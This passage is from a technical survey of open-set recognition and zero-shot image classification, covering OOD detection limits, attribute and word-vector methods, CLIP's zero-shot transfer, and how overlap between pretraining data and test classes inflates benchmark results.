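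The hypothesis also suggests that such detectors may miss a zebra standing next to a horse, because the horse activates all the familiar features. They can mistake a zebra on its own for a horse if it activates enough of the same features. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) calls this mistake the "familiarity trap", in which classifiers tend to give confident wrong labels to unknown classes that closely resemble known ones.

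### Limits on any detector

Some limits apply whatever score a detector uses. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Fang, Li and colleagues call detection "learnable" if some training procedure, using only known examples, is guaranteed to approach the lowest error its type of classifier can achieve as the data grow. It must do so at the same rate for every combination of known and unknown inputs under consideration.

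They prove that this is impossible if any combination is allowed. The main difficulty is overlap between known and unknown inputs. Suppose mules are an unknown class, and some photographs could show either a horse or a mule. The best classifier accepts these photographs as horses if mules are rare and rejects them if mules are common. The training set contains no mules in either case, so it can't be used to tell which classifier is better, and any procedure must do badly in one of the two situations.

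Detection can remain unlearnable even without overlap, because a finite training set leaves gaps where either known or unknown pictures might fall. Fang and colleagues show that, for one standard type of network, detection without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital pictures meet this condition, but the number of possible colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels has about 7,400 digits, so the guarantee may have little practical value. In an extended version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), they prove similar impossibility results for AUROC, which doesn't depend on how common the unknown inputs are.

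Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) prove in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* that, without assumptions about which unknown inputs matter, no method is guaranteed to beat chance. This is because, whatever score a detector uses, the unknown pictures could be among those it rates most familiar.

These theorems rule out general guarantees, but detectors can still perform well. Fang and colleagues find that detection is learnable when unknown pictures clearly differ from known ones in content and style, and they recommend different detectors for different situations. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, show that several of the negative results become positive under a weaker, "non-uniform" definition of learnability, which roughly means that the amount of data needed may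 vary from case to case. Still, a high AUROC on one set of unknown classes is evidence about other classes only to the extent that they resemble the ones tested.

### Backbones that have already seen the unknowns

The layers that a developer copies from a pretrained network are often called its backbone. Many developers pretrain on ImageNet-21K, the full ImageNet collection of about 21,000 categories, before they fine-tune on the standard 1,000. The "unknown" classes in the ImageNet part of the Semantic Shift Benchmark come from the same full collection, so a backbone pretrained on it has already been trained on labelled examples of many of these classes, just as the hot dog detector's backbone had been trained on hot dogs.

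In the results of Vaze and colleagues, one network, a vision transformer, departed from the general trend between accuracy and AUROC. They point out that it had benefited from pretraining on categories in the unknown sets. For the bird, car and aircraft tests, they avoided the usual ImageNet pretraining because its categories overlap with theirs, and started instead from a network pretrained without labels on photographs of places.

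The problem is harder to rule out with newer backbones, which are trained on very large collections. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested DINOv2, a network pretrained on unlabelled pictures. Without fine-tuning it, they scored each input by its distance from the nearest ImageNet training pictures in the embedding space. At a threshold that accepted 95% of known pictures, the detector also accepted an average of 29% of unknown pictures across four datasets, a result comparable to that of much more complicated methods. Fine-tuning on the known classes made detection worse on three of the four datasets.

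This qualifies the familiarity hypothesis, since distance-based scores can evidently work well when the embedding has features for more than the known classes. Those extra features are an advantage in a working system, but the result is much weaker as evidence about new categories, because the pretraining data may well have included pictures of many "unknown" categories, even if unlabelled.

### Moths and other insects

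Biology has categories that are new in a stronger sense. *Open-Insect* (Chen, Lang and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that 90% of the Earth's species are completely unknown. Its benchmark tests whether a classifier trained on a region's known moths can reject other insects, ranging from species in the same genus as a known moth to insects that aren't moths. According to *TerraIncognita* (2025), the benchmark also includes species that are probably still undescribed. No pretraining collection can contain correctly labelled examples of those species, although it might contain unlabelled pictures of them.

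Chen and colleagues compared 38 methods and found that simple scores applied to a trained classifier remained a strong baseline. *CUBE* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes a newer comparison on the benchmark's Central American moths. The table shows AUROC and accuracy, in percent, for five of its 12 entries.

| Method | Unknown local moths | Unknown moths from elsewhere | Other insects | Accuracy on known species |
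|---|---|---|---|---|
| NECO (2024) | 79.5 | 78.9 | 95.5 | 93.7 |
| Mahalanobis++ (2025) | 88.0 | 88.7 | 97.4 | 93.7 |
| FDBD (2024) | 92.7 | 94.3 | 96.2 | 93.7 |
| MixOE (2023) | 95.0 | 98.1 | 98.1 | 94.5 |
| CUBE (2026) | 95.8 | 98.7 | 99.1 | 94.9 |

The first three methods apply different scores to the same trained classifier, so their accuracy is identical. Their AUROC on local moths still ranges from 79.5% to 92.7%, which shows that the choice of score matters as well as the classifier. Mahalanobis++, a revised version of the method that did badly in Dietterich and Guyer's tests, is the best of the three on other insects but much weaker on local moths.

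MixOE and CUBE also train on auxiliary species, which are neither known classes nor part of the test. CUBE matches each auxiliary species to the known species it most resembles and learns a separate boundary around each known species, on the assumption that an unknown moth usually resembles only one or two known ones. Most of the benefit seems to come from having the extra species. In Tan and colleagues' breakdown, the simplest use of them raised AUROC on local moths from 92.9% to 94.9%, while accuracy fell from 93.7% to 93.5%. The later refinements together added 0.9 points. This result fits Dietterich and Guyer's prediction about additional classes, but the benefit also depends on having auxiliary species that resemble the unknown ones.

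A version of CUBE that also uses each photograph's location reached 99.7% on moths from elsewhere. This is useful in the field, but the location may reveal that a moth is from elsewhere even if the picture alone would not.

Tan and colleagues also tested the methods on insects from Barro Colorado Island in Panama. CUBE's AUROC was 96.1%, but its area under the precision-recall curve was only 38.8%, though this was the highest of any method. This area averages precision, the share of rejected insects that really are unknown, over different thresholds. Unlike AUROC, it falls when unknown inputs are rare. A biologist looking through CUBE's rejections for new species would still have to sort out many known ones.

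## How can a model recognise a category from a description alone?

An open-set detector can flag a moth as belonging to none of the species it was trained on, but a biologist still has to name it. If a field guide describes the species, a model might be able to name the moth without having trained on any photographs of that species. This is zero-shot learning in its original, class-level sense, though the term later took on a wider sense with models trained on web data. Classes with labelled training examples are called seen, and those with only descriptions are called unseen.

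### Descriptions as lists of properties

In *Zero-Data Learning of New Tasks* (2008), Larochelle, Erhan and Bengio studied models that receive a description of a task instead of examples. They tested these models on character recognition and a ranking problem from drug discovery. The term "zero-shot learning" first appeared in *Zero-Shot Learning with Semantic Output Codes* (2009), by Palatucci, Pomerleau and colleagues.

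Palatucci and colleagues based their classifier on speech recognisers, which don't need recordings of every word because they can detect individual sounds and look up which word they form. The classifier predicts an object's properties and then looks up the class whose listed properties match best. In their example, the properties are furry, has a tail, breathes underwater, carnivorous and slow-moving, and the entry for "dog" is 1, 1, 0, 1, 0. A system that has learned to detect these properties in other animals could recognise a dog without training on any dogs.

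The number of mistakes such a system can tolerate depends on how similar the entries in its table are. If the entry for "dog" differs from every other entry in at least three properties, it is still the closest match when the system gets one property wrong. But if "dog" and "wolf" differ in only one property, a single mistake can make the system label a dog as a wolf. Palatucci and colleagues used this idea to prove the first formal guarantee for recognising new classes. However, the proof in effect assumes that the property detectors are as reliable on new classes as on the training classes, which is much of what needs to be tested experimentally.

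In their own experiment, nine people thought about 60 objects, such as a bear or a truck, while a scanner recorded their brain activity. Online workers had rated each object on 218 questions, including whether it is man-made and whether you can hold it. The model trained on scans for 58 of the objects, then chose which of the remaining two a new scan belonged to. It was right 80.9% of the time, against 50% by chance. Accuracy was 69.7% when the properties were computed from word statistics instead of human ratings.

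In a harder version of the test, the model had to pick the one word left out of its training from all 60 words. It succeeded in 12 of 540 trials, barely more than the nine expected by chance. When it had to pick from 941 nouns, it succeeded in 26 trials, compared with fewer than one expected by chance. The longer list was apparently easier because it contained none of the 59 training words. Palatucci and colleagues considered the model "undoubtedly biased" towards properties resembling those of its training words.

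Earlier in 2009, Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling had applied a similar idea to photographs in *Learning to detect unseen object classes by between-class attribute transfer*. They argued that training examples are usually lacking, since the world contains tens of thousands of object classes and few of them have labelled collections. Their dataset, Animals with Attributes, has 30,475 pictures of 50 animals and a table of 85 attributes for each animal. The table comes from earlier work by Osherson, according to *A dataset for Attribute Based Classification*, the data's download page at the Austrian research institute ISTA. In the standard test, a model trains on 40 of the animals and then has to identify the other ten.

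Describing each class takes far fewer entries than describing each picture. The table of 50 classes and 85 attributes has 4,250 entries, whereas describing every picture separately would take about 2.6 million. But class-level descriptions make the training data less accurate, since a horse photographed from the neck up is still labelled as having hooves.

### Direct attribute prediction

The best-known early method, direct attribute prediction, trains a separate detector for each attribute on the seen classes. Suppose the detectors examine a new picture and report a probability of 0.9 for stripes, 0.8 for hooves and 0.1 for aquatic. The table lists a zebra as (1, 1, 0) and a horse as (0, 1, 0). If an animal should have an attribute, the system uses the detector's probability. If it shouldn't, the system uses one minus that probability. It then multiplies the results:

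| Candidate | Stripes | Hooves | Aquatic | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra (1, 1, 0) | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.648 |
| Horse (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.072 |

The zebra scores nine times as high, entirely because of the stripes. The system could have learned to detect stripes from tigers, but if no seen class had stripes, it would have no examples to learn from and the description would be useless.

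*Zero-Shot Learning* (Xian, Lampert and colleagues, 2017) gives the full formula, which also divides each factor by a prior, the fraction of training classes that share the candidate's value for that attribute. Suppose 10% of the training classes have stripes, and the stripe detector gives a probability of only 0.3 for a badly lit zebra. Without priors, "horse" beats "zebra" by 0.7 to 0.3. With priors, the zebra's factor is 0.3/0.1 = 3 and the horse's is 0.7/0.9 = 0.78, so "zebra" wins. Dividing by the prior keeps the rarity of stripes among the training classes from counting against an unseen class that has them.

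Indirect attribute prediction starts from an ordinary classifier for the seen classes and converts its class scores into attribute scores. A picture that scores 0.6 for tiger and 0.4 for horse gets 0.6 for stripes and 0.4 for hooves. The rest of the calculation is the same as in direct attribute prediction.

Multiplying the factors treats each attribute as separate evidence, so if the table lists both "hooves" and "grazes", the system may count much the same evidence twice. Another weakness, noted by Xian and colleagues, is that the detectors are trained to predict attributes rather than to choose the right animal.

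### Word vectors instead of attributes

Later methods learned the match between pictures and descriptions directly. Attribute label embedding (ALE), for example, learns a weight for each pairing of an attribute with a number in the picture's embedding. It adjusts the weights until the correct class's attributes score higher than those of other classes. Somebody still has to fill in the table that lists each class's attributes.

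*DeViSE: A Deep Visual-Semantic Embedding Model* (Frome, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) introduced a method that needs only class names. It begins with a language model trained on 5.7 million Wikipedia documents to predict the words that occur near each term. The training gives each term a word vector, which is a list of 500 or 1,000 numbers. Terms that occur in similar contexts get similar vectors. For example, the terms whose vectors are closest to that of "tiger shark" all refer to other sharks.

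Frome and colleagues then took an image network trained on the 1,000 standard ImageNet categories and removed its softmax layer. In its place they put a layer that converts the picture's embedding into a list as long as a word vector. They trained this layer to make the picture's vector more similar to the correct name than to any wrong name, by a margin of at least 0.1:

loss for each wrong name = max(0, 0.1 − similarity to correct name + similarity to wrong name)

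If a picture of a horse has a similarity of 0.60 to "horse" and 0.55 to "cow", the loss is 0.05. If the similarity to "cow" drops to 0.40, the loss is zero and that pair no longer affects training. Training that only moved each picture closer to the correct name gave about half the accuracy, probably because that loss doesn't penalise cases where a wrong name is even closer.

The system labels a new picture with the name whose word vector is nearest, whether or not that name was in the image training set. Frome and colleagues tested it on ImageNet categories outside the standard 1,000. The easiest test used 1,589 categories within two steps of a training category on ImageNet's tree. The table shows how often, in percent, the correct name came first and how often it was in the top 20.

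| Unseen categories | First, unseen names only | Top 20, unseen names only | First, training names added | Top 20, training names added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,589 (within two steps) | 6.0 | 36.4 | 0.8 | 22.7 |
| 7,860 (within three steps) | 1.7 | 12.5 | 0.5 | 9.7 |
| 20,841 (all) | 0.8 | 6.0 | 0.3 | 5.3 |

With 1,589 candidate names, an accuracy of 6.0% is nearly 100 times chance but still too low to rely on. Adding the training names to the list cut accuracy to 0.8%. Top-20 accuracy fell much less, so the correct name was often still near the top, behind some of the training names.

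The training images included none of these categories, but the language model had already learned vectors for their names from Wikipedia. This is legitimate, since the description comes from that text.

### When seen classes compete

Until 2016, researchers nearly always tested zero-shot methods only on images from unseen classes, with only those classes as possible answers. In practice, a system that can name an unseen class, such as zebras, will also be shown classes it was trained on, such as horses, probably more often. In *An Empirical Study and Analysis of Generalized Zero-Shot Learning for Object Recognition*, Chao, Changpinyo and colleagues (2016) argued for testing on images from both seen and unseen classes, with both as possible answers, a setting called generalised zero-shot learning.

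They measured how adding the seen classes to the possible answers changed accuracy on unseen classes. The table gives their results, in percent, for Animals with Attributes and for a dataset of 200 bird species, 50 of them unseen. ConSE averages the descriptions of the seen classes that a picture most resembles, then picks the unseen class whose description is closest to that average. SynC builds a classifier for each unseen class by combining components learned from the seen ones.

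| Method | Animals, 10 unseen answers | Animals, all 50 answers | Birds, 50 unseen answers | Birds, all 200 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct attribute prediction | 51.1 | 2.4 | 38.8 | 4.0 |
| ConSE | 63.7 | 9.5 | 35.8 | 1.8 |
| SynC | 73.4 | 0.4 | 54.4 | 13.2 |

SynC had the highest accuracy of the three on unseen animals, at 73.4%, but this fell to 0.4% once the seen animals were also possible answers. Its accuracy on seen animals stayed at 81.0%. The longer list of possible answers can't alone explain so large a fall. Chao and colleagues attribute it to the lack of unseen classes in training, which means the model never learns to give zebras a low "horse" score.

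Their remedy, calibrated stacking, is to subtract a constant from the score of every seen class. In this example the constant is 0.2:

| Picture | Horse score (seen) | Zebra score (unseen) | Answer | Horse score minus 0.2 | New answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | 0.9 | 0.6 | Horse | 0.7 | Horse |
| Zebra | 0.8 | 0.7 | Horse | 0.6 | Zebra |

Subtracting 0.4 would lower the horse's score on its own picture to 0.5, and the system would call both animals zebras. The choice of constant therefore trades accuracy on seen classes against accuracy on unseen ones. Chao and colleagues plot the two accuracies against each other for all values of the constant and summarise the result by the area under the curve, which is at most 1. SynC scored 0.583 on the animals.

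Calibrated stacking resembles open-set recognition followed by naming. With a constant of 0.2, the system chooses an unseen class whenever the best unseen score comes within 0.2 of the best seen score. An earlier approach used a separate detector to decide whether a picture belonged to any seen class before naming it. The better of two such detectors, combined with SynC, reached an area of only 0.424. Such a detector has no access to the descriptions of the unseen classes, whereas calibrated stacking compares how well the seen and unseen classes fit the picture.

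Xian and colleagues recommended a simpler summary, the harmonic mean of the two accuracies:

harmonic mean = 2 × seen accuracy × unseen accuracy ÷ (seen accuracy + unseen accuracy)

The harmonic mean of 80% accuracy on seen classes and 20% on unseen ones is 2 × 80 × 20 ÷ (80 + 20) = 32%. The ordinary average is 50%, which hides how badly the system does on unseen classes. In tests on animals, direct attribute prediction got 84.7% on seen classes and 0.0% on unseen ones, while ALE got 81.8% and 14.0%. The ordinary averages are 42% and 48%, but the harmonic means are 0% and 23.9%.

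A method with a harmonic mean of zero may still have learned something about the unseen classes. Xian and colleagues generally compared the scores without calibrating them. In the tests by Chao and colleagues, direct attribute prediction also named very few unseen animals before calibration, but its area under the curve with calibrated stacking was 0.366. The method had learned much of the information about the unseen classes, but the seen classes' higher scores had masked it.

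### Generating the missing examples

Another remedy is to generate artificial training examples for the unseen classes, in the form of embeddings, which are far simpler than pictures. The system first learns from the seen classes how a class's description relates to the embeddings of its pictures. Suppose one number in the embedding averages 2 for horses, and the system has learned from tigers and other striped animals that stripes add 3. It then predicts an average of 5 for zebras. After doing this for every number in the embedding, and predicting how widely each one varies, it can generate any number of artificial zebra embeddings. An ordinary classifier can then train on these alongside real horse embeddings, so that training lowers the "horse" score on artificial zebras.

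The artificial examples contain no information about zebras beyond the description and the patterns found in other animals. If stripes affect the embedding differently in zebras and tigers, the classifier learns the wrong features for zebras.

An early method of this family, GFZSL, predicts a bell-shaped distribution for each unseen class and assigns a picture to the class under which the picture's embedding is most probable. It ranked first of 13 methods in Xian and colleagues' ordinary zero-shot tests on datasets with attributes. But it doesn't train a classifier on artificial examples, and it got at most 2.5% of pictures from unseen classes right when seen classes were also possible answers. It also did badly on ImageNet, where it had to use word vectors. On categories within two steps of the training set, its accuracy was 1.45%, compared with 9.26% for SynC. Xian and colleagues suggest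 that generative methods may need descriptions as informative as attributes.

### Test classes that weren't unseen

By 2017, most zero-shot systems computed their embeddings with a network pretrained on the 1,000 standard ImageNet categories. Xian and colleagues compared these categories with the test classes of the usual datasets. Six of the ten "unseen" animals (the chimpanzee, giant panda, leopard, Persian cat, pig and hippopotamus) were among the pretraining categories. Seven of the 12 test classes in aPY, a small dataset of assorted objects, were also among them, including the zebra, the textbook example of an animal recognised from its description. Only one of the 50 bird species in the test classes overlapped.

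As with the hot dog detector, the networks had already trained on labelled pictures of these overlapping classes, and all the methods were more accurate on them than on the other test classes. Xian and colleagues chose new test classes that weren't in the pretraining set and reran 13 methods. For animals, they used Animals with Attributes 2, a new collection of 37,322 freely licensed pictures of the same 50 species. The table shows the percentage accuracy of five methods when they could choose only from unseen classes. SAE, the only one not mentioned earlier, requires that the picture's embedding can be reconstructed from the predicted attributes.

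| Method | Animals, old split | Animals, corrected split | Birds, old split | Birds, corrected split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct attribute prediction | 58.7 | 46.1 | 37.5 | 40.0 |
| DeViSE | 68.6 | 59.7 | 53.2 | 52.0 |
| ALE | 80.3 | 62.5 | 53.2 | 54.9 |
| SynC | 71.2 | 46.6 | 54.1 | 55.6 |
| SAE | 80.7 | 54.1 | 33.4 | 33.3 |

Every method did worse on the corrected animal split, and average accuracy across all 13 fell from 69% to 53%. Accuracy on birds hardly changed, as expected from the small overlap. SAE had been the most accurate method on animals, but on the corrected split it was well behind ALE.

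Some of the fall may have occurred because the new split also tests different animals, which could be harder to tell apart. On aPY, nine of the 13 methods did better on the corrected split, even though more than half of the old test classes had been in the pretraining set. The choice of test classes evidently affects scores for reasons other than overlap too, especially in a dataset with only 12 test classes.

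Xian and colleagues found other problems with published results. Two papers had tested on ten classes of scenes instead of the usual 72. Another had used a network pretrained on Places, which shares categories with that scene dataset, and reported 62.8% accuracy, compared with 59.1% for a network pretrained on ImageNet. Some methods also trained on unlabelled pictures of the unseen classes, which raised GFZSL's accuracy on the corrected animal split from 63.8% to 78.6%. This can be sensible, but "unseen" then means only "unlabelled", and Xian and colleagues considered it unfair to compare such methods with the others.

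### The quality of the description

Even on the corrected splits, the best methods picked the right animal out of ten over 60% of the time and the right bird out of 50 over half the time, compared with 10% and 2% by chance. Class-level zero-shot learning therefore worked, at least in small tests with only unseen classes as answers. But people had already done the hardest part of describing a new category by deciding which properties distinguish one bird from another and recording 312 of them for each species, including the unseen ones.

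Without that help, the methods did far worse. When Xian and colleagues tested methods on about 20,000 unseen ImageNet categories, with word vectors as the only descriptions, none reached 1%. An experiment by Chao and colleagues suggests that poor descriptions were largely the cause. They replaced each category's word vector with the average embedding of some of its pictures and left the rest of the method unchanged. This is no longer zero-shot learning, but it shows how much a better description could help. On 1,000 seen and 1,000 unseen categories, the area under the seen-unseen curve was 0.04 with word vectors, 0.08 with one picture per category and 0.25 with 100. A conventional classifier trained on labelled pictures of all 2,000 categories reached 0.35. A single picture was a better description than a word vector, which reflects how people use a word more than what the object looks like.

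Vision-language models such as CLIP, which trained on 400 million pictures with accompanying text, have largely replaced these methods, so their accuracies are now of historical interest. *Adapting Vision-Language Models Without Labels* (Dong, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) explains that CLIP computes one embedding from the picture and another from a phrase such as "a photo of a zebra", then compares them by cosine similarity. This is close to what DeViSE did, except that CLIP's text embedding comes from a network trained together with the image network. CLIP doesn't need a table of attributes, but its training pictures may include zebras because nobody excluded them.

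Developers can add category descriptions written by a language model. Dong and colleagues describe two systems, DCLIP and CuPL, that use GPT-3 to list the visual features of each category. Another system, WaffleCLIP, adds random words to the category names and gets comparable results. If accuracy improves after a description is added, that is therefore weak evidence that the model uses the description's meaning to recognise the category.

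## What does "zero-shot" mean for models trained on web data?

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) introduced CLIP in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* and widened the meaning of "zero-shot". They acknowledge that in computer vision the term usually refers to recognising unseen object categories, but they use it for "generalization to unseen datasets", which they call zero-shot transfer. An unseen dataset needn't contain any unseen categories. For example, a new collection of zebra photographs is an unseen dataset even for a model trained on thousands of other photographs of zebras.

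Radford and colleagues chose this sense because they wanted to measure how well a model learns tasks during pretraining, rather than how useful its embeddings are for further training. There was a precedent in language research, where a model trained to generate Wikipedia articles had unexpectedly learned to transliterate names between languages. They treated each image dataset as a stand-in for a task, in the spirit of the "zero-data learning" that Larochelle and colleagues had proposed.

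"Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision", which introduced CLIP, uses zero-shot transfer to measure how well a model learns new tasks, but notes that some datasets don't clearly correspond to a real task. SVHN tests a real task, reading house numbers, but it is unclear what real task CIFAR-10 measures, since researchers built it as a general benchmark. On datasets like CIFAR-10, the paper argues, zero-shot transfer tests robustness to distribution shift more than the ability to learn new tasks. The shift is often covariate, meaning that familiar categories appear in an unfamiliar style.

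### Training on captions

To collect CLIP's 400 million image-text pairs for training, Radford and colleagues searched the web for images whose accompanying text contained any of 500,000 queries, and kept up to 20,000 pairs per query. The queries included every word that occurs at least 100 times in English Wikipedia and every entry in WordNet, the lexical database from which ImageNet takes its categories. They had therefore searched for the name of every ImageNet category.

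Each training step uses a batch of 32,768 pairs and compares every picture with every caption. That makes about a billion comparisons, of which only 32,768 are between a picture and its own caption. The contrastive loss rewards the network for giving these true pairs the highest similarity:

loss for picture i = −log [ e^(s × cos(picture i, caption i)) ÷ sum over all captions j of e^(s × cos(picture i, caption j)) ]

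This is the usual cross-entropy loss, with the captions in the batch as the possible answers. Training adjusts the scale s along with the rest of the network. A second loss does the same for each caption, with the pictures as the possible answers, and the total is the average of the two. *Generalizing Vision-Language Models to Novel Domains* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the effect as pulling matched pairs closer and pushing the others away, and writes the formula with a temperature equal to 1/s.

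Radford and colleagues first trained a network to predict the exact words of each caption, but it learned to recognise ImageNet categories far more slowly than a network trained to match pictures with captions. Matching is easier because the network only has to pick the right caption. They suggest viewing each training step as a classification test with 32,768 classes, each defined by a caption and represented by one picture. CLIP can then choose from a list of category names without further training by treating the names as captions.

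### From label to probability

To classify a picture, a user supplies a query set, the list of possible labels. A label alone can be ambiguous. ImageNet has separate categories for the bird and the machine called a crane, and "boxer" in a pet dataset means a dog but could also mean an athlete. Single words are also rare as captions on the web. Radford and colleagues therefore put each label into a prompt, such as "A photo of a zebra." This raised accuracy on ImageNet by 1.3 percentage points. Averaging the text embeddings from 80 prompts added another 3.5 points.

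Suppose a photograph of a zebra has cosine similarities of 0.28, 0.25 and 0.20 with the prompts for zebra, horse and cow. CLIP multiplies them by the scale, here 100, and applies softmax:

| | Zebra | Horse | Cow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Score after scaling | 28 | 25 | 20 |
| Probability | 95% | 5% | 0.03% |
| Probability without scaling | 35% | 34% | 32% |

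Without the scale, the three probabilities would be almost equal, because cosine similarities can't differ by more than 2 and usually differ by much less. The scale starts at about 14, and Radford and colleagues capped it at 100 to keep training stable. A softmax depends only on the differences between the similarities, so the correct answer can get a high probability with a similarity of only 0.28. If the user had left "zebra" off the list, "horse" would have got 99% with the same similarities.

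CLIP's classifier has the same form as the last layer of an ordinary classifier, except that the weights for each category come from the text encoder instead of labelled pictures. Developers still test newer encoders this way. For example, *Efficient Universal Perception Encoder* (2026) describes passing the 1,000 ImageNet category names through the text encoder to create the weights, then taking their dot product with each picture's embedding.

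### CLIP's results in 2021

CLIP's best version reached 76.2% zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet. The previous result was 11.5%, from a 2017 system called Visual N-Grams, though CLIP had ten times as much data and far more computing power. CLIP also matched the accuracy of the original ResNet-50, a standard image network trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled pictures. Radford and colleagues then compared CLIP with a classifier trained on each dataset's labels using ResNet-50's embeddings, and CLIP did better on 16 of 27 datasets.

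Its accuracy varied enormously between datasets. These figures are for a version that takes slightly smaller pictures than the best one:

| Dataset | What the model must identify | Chance (%) | CLIP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| STL-10 | Common animals and vehicles | 10 | 99.3 |
| Oxford-IIIT Pets | Breeds of cat and dog | 3 | 93.5 |
| Food-101 | Dishes | 1 | 92.9 |
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 10 | 87.2 |
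| ImageNet | 1,000 varied categories | 0.1 | 75.3 |
| EuroSAT | Land use in satellite images | 10 | 59.9 |
| PatchCamelyon | Tumour tissue in lymph nodes | 50 | 58.8 |
| GTSRB | German traffic signs | 2 | 50.3 |
| FGVC Aircraft | Models of aircraft | 1 | 36.1 |
| CLEVR Counts | Number of objects in a scene | 13 | 24.3 |
| KITTI Distance | Distance to the nearest car | 25 | 23.1 |

CLIP did worst on tasks that captions rarely describe, such as counting objects or judging distances. But a simple classifier trained on raw pixels also beats it on MNIST, even though handwritten digits are very familiar categories. Radford and colleagues searched the pretraining data and found almost no images resembling MNIST digits. They concluded that CLIP does little to solve brittle generalisation and is instead meant to avoid it, by training on so much varied data that almost any test image will resemble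 something in it.

Another of their experiments supports this view. They trained the same model design on equal-sized samples of CLIP's own data and YFCC100M, a public photograph collection. Average zero-shot accuracy was almost the same, at 30.0% with CLIP's data and 29.6% with YFCC100M. But accuracy was 21.7% and 48.6% on flowers, 4.5% and 19.9% on birds, and 10.9% and 3.8% on cars. The method was identical, so these differences must come mostly from what each collection contained.

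Leaving the target dataset out of training has a measurable benefit. Radford and colleagues trained a classifier on CLIP's embeddings of ImageNet's labelled pictures. This raised accuracy on ImageNet by 9.2 points to 85.4%, but slightly lowered average accuracy on seven related test sets, which include sketches and video frames of similar categories. The gain was largely specific to ImageNet's style of picture. This is good evidence for their view that zero-shot transfer to datasets of this kind tests robustness.

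"Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision" compares CLIP with people. Five volunteers sorted 3,669 pet photographs into 37 breeds without seeing any examples or searching the internet, and averaged 54% accuracy. After seeing one example of each breed, they averaged 76%. CLIP scored 93.5% with no examples. But "no examples" means only that none were supplied during the experiment. The volunteers had presumably seen some of the breeds before, and CLIP had very probably trained on captioned pictures of most of them.

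### Copies of test pictures

Web training data may include the test images themselves. Removing these copies before training would have required knowing every future test in advance, so Radford and colleagues instead measured the effect of the copies after training. They trained a separate network to detect near-duplicates, including cropped, resized and recoloured versions. For each dataset, they then compared CLIP's accuracy on all the test images with its accuracy on those with no detected copy in the training data.

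Of 35 datasets, nine had no detected overlap, and the median overlap was 2.2%. Copies rarely changed overall accuracy by more than 0.1 points. The largest gain was 0.6 points on Birdsnap, where 12.1% of the test bird pictures had copies. This implies that CLIP was about 5 points more accurate on pictures with copies than on the others. Copies can therefore help noticeably, but there were too few to change overall accuracy much. The dataset with the most overlap, at 21.5%, tests whether a model can identify the country where a photograph was taken. Accuracy on it rose by only 0.2 points, perhaps because the copies' captions often didn't mention the location.

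Radford and colleagues acknowledge two weaknesses in the analysis. They couldn't check how many copies the detector had missed among 400 million pictures. The copied pictures might also be easier or harder than the rest. In one video dataset, accuracy was 20 points lower on the supposed copies, many of which were black frames between scenes.

Even a perfect duplicate detector would find only copies of the test pictures. It would miss a different photograph of the same breed of dog, captioned with the breed's name, which would still teach the model the category. The overlap analysis is therefore fairly convincing evidence that CLIP hadn't just memorised the test pictures, but it doesn't show whether the categories were new to the model.

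Some later authors nevertheless describe zero-shot transfer as if it involved new categories. Cazares (2026), in *The Emerging Paradigm of Geospatial Foundation Models*, says that training on images and captions allows a model to generalise to "concepts not seen during pre-training". That may sometimes be true, but CLIP's benchmark results can't establish it, since nobody removed the tested categories from the training data. CLIP also generalised poorly to satellite images, the subject of Cazares's survey, and Li and colleagues list them among the kinds of data that vision-language models perform poorly on unless developers adapt the models.

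### Newer encoders

The best encoders of 2025 and 2026 score well above CLIP on ImageNet. The figures in the table come from the three papers that introduced these encoders: *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025), *Perception Encoder* (Bolya, Huang and colleagues, 2025) and *TIPSv2* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2026).

| Encoder | Year | Zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|
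| CLIP | 2021 | 75.5 |
| CoCa | 2022 | 86.3 |
| SigLIP 2 | 2025 | 85.0 |
| Perception Encoder | 2025 | 85.4 |
| DINOv3 | 2025 | 82.3 |
| TIPSv2 | 2026 | 80.7 |

Perception Encoder makes about 40% fewer errors than CLIP. It improves much more on aircraft, where its accuracy is 78.2% compared with CLIP's 36.1%. But on iNaturalist, a large collection of plant and animal species, it reaches only 41.1%, and SigLIP 2 reaches 31.5%.

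These encoders differ from CLIP in several ways. SigLIP 2 replaces the contrastive loss with a separate yes-or-no decision about whether each image and text match. It trained on a dataset of 10 billion images, and Perception Encoder trained on 5.4 billion image-text pairs. TIPSv2 used only 116 million images, and Cao and colleagues designed it for a wide range of tasks rather than for ImageNet classification.

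CoCa, one of several older proprietary models trained on JFT-3B, an internal Google dataset, has the highest figure in the table. Bolya and colleagues think it was probably tuned somewhat for ImageNet. That would make the comparison less fair, but the same concern applies in milder forms to other encoders. Radford and colleagues repeatedly checked CLIP's accuracy on full validation sets, often with thousands of labelled examples, while developing it, which they acknowledge is unrealistic for a true zero-shot setting. Bolya and colleagues judged each change to their own training recipe by its zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet and five related test sets.

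The target dataset can also influence which pictures the model trains on. Tschannen and colleagues note that the developers of DFN, another encoder, selected its training data with a filtering network they had fine-tuned on ImageNet. The largest version of DFN that Tschannen and colleagues compare scores 83.4% on ImageNet. Its developers could call this result zero-shot because the encoder didn't train on ImageNet's labels, even though those labels influenced the selection of its training data.

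Captions written by other models make the training data even harder to trace. TIPSv2 trained partly on captions generated by PaliGemma and Gemini, two Google models that process images and text. In one example from Cao and colleagues, the web text consists mostly of meaningless codes and the word "car", while Gemini's caption identifies the car as a Mercedes-Benz AMG GT Roadster. A search of the web text for that name would miss the picture, even though the encoder trained on the name. Anyone who wants to show that a category was absent would have to search the generated captions too.

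### "Novel" classes in prompt tuning

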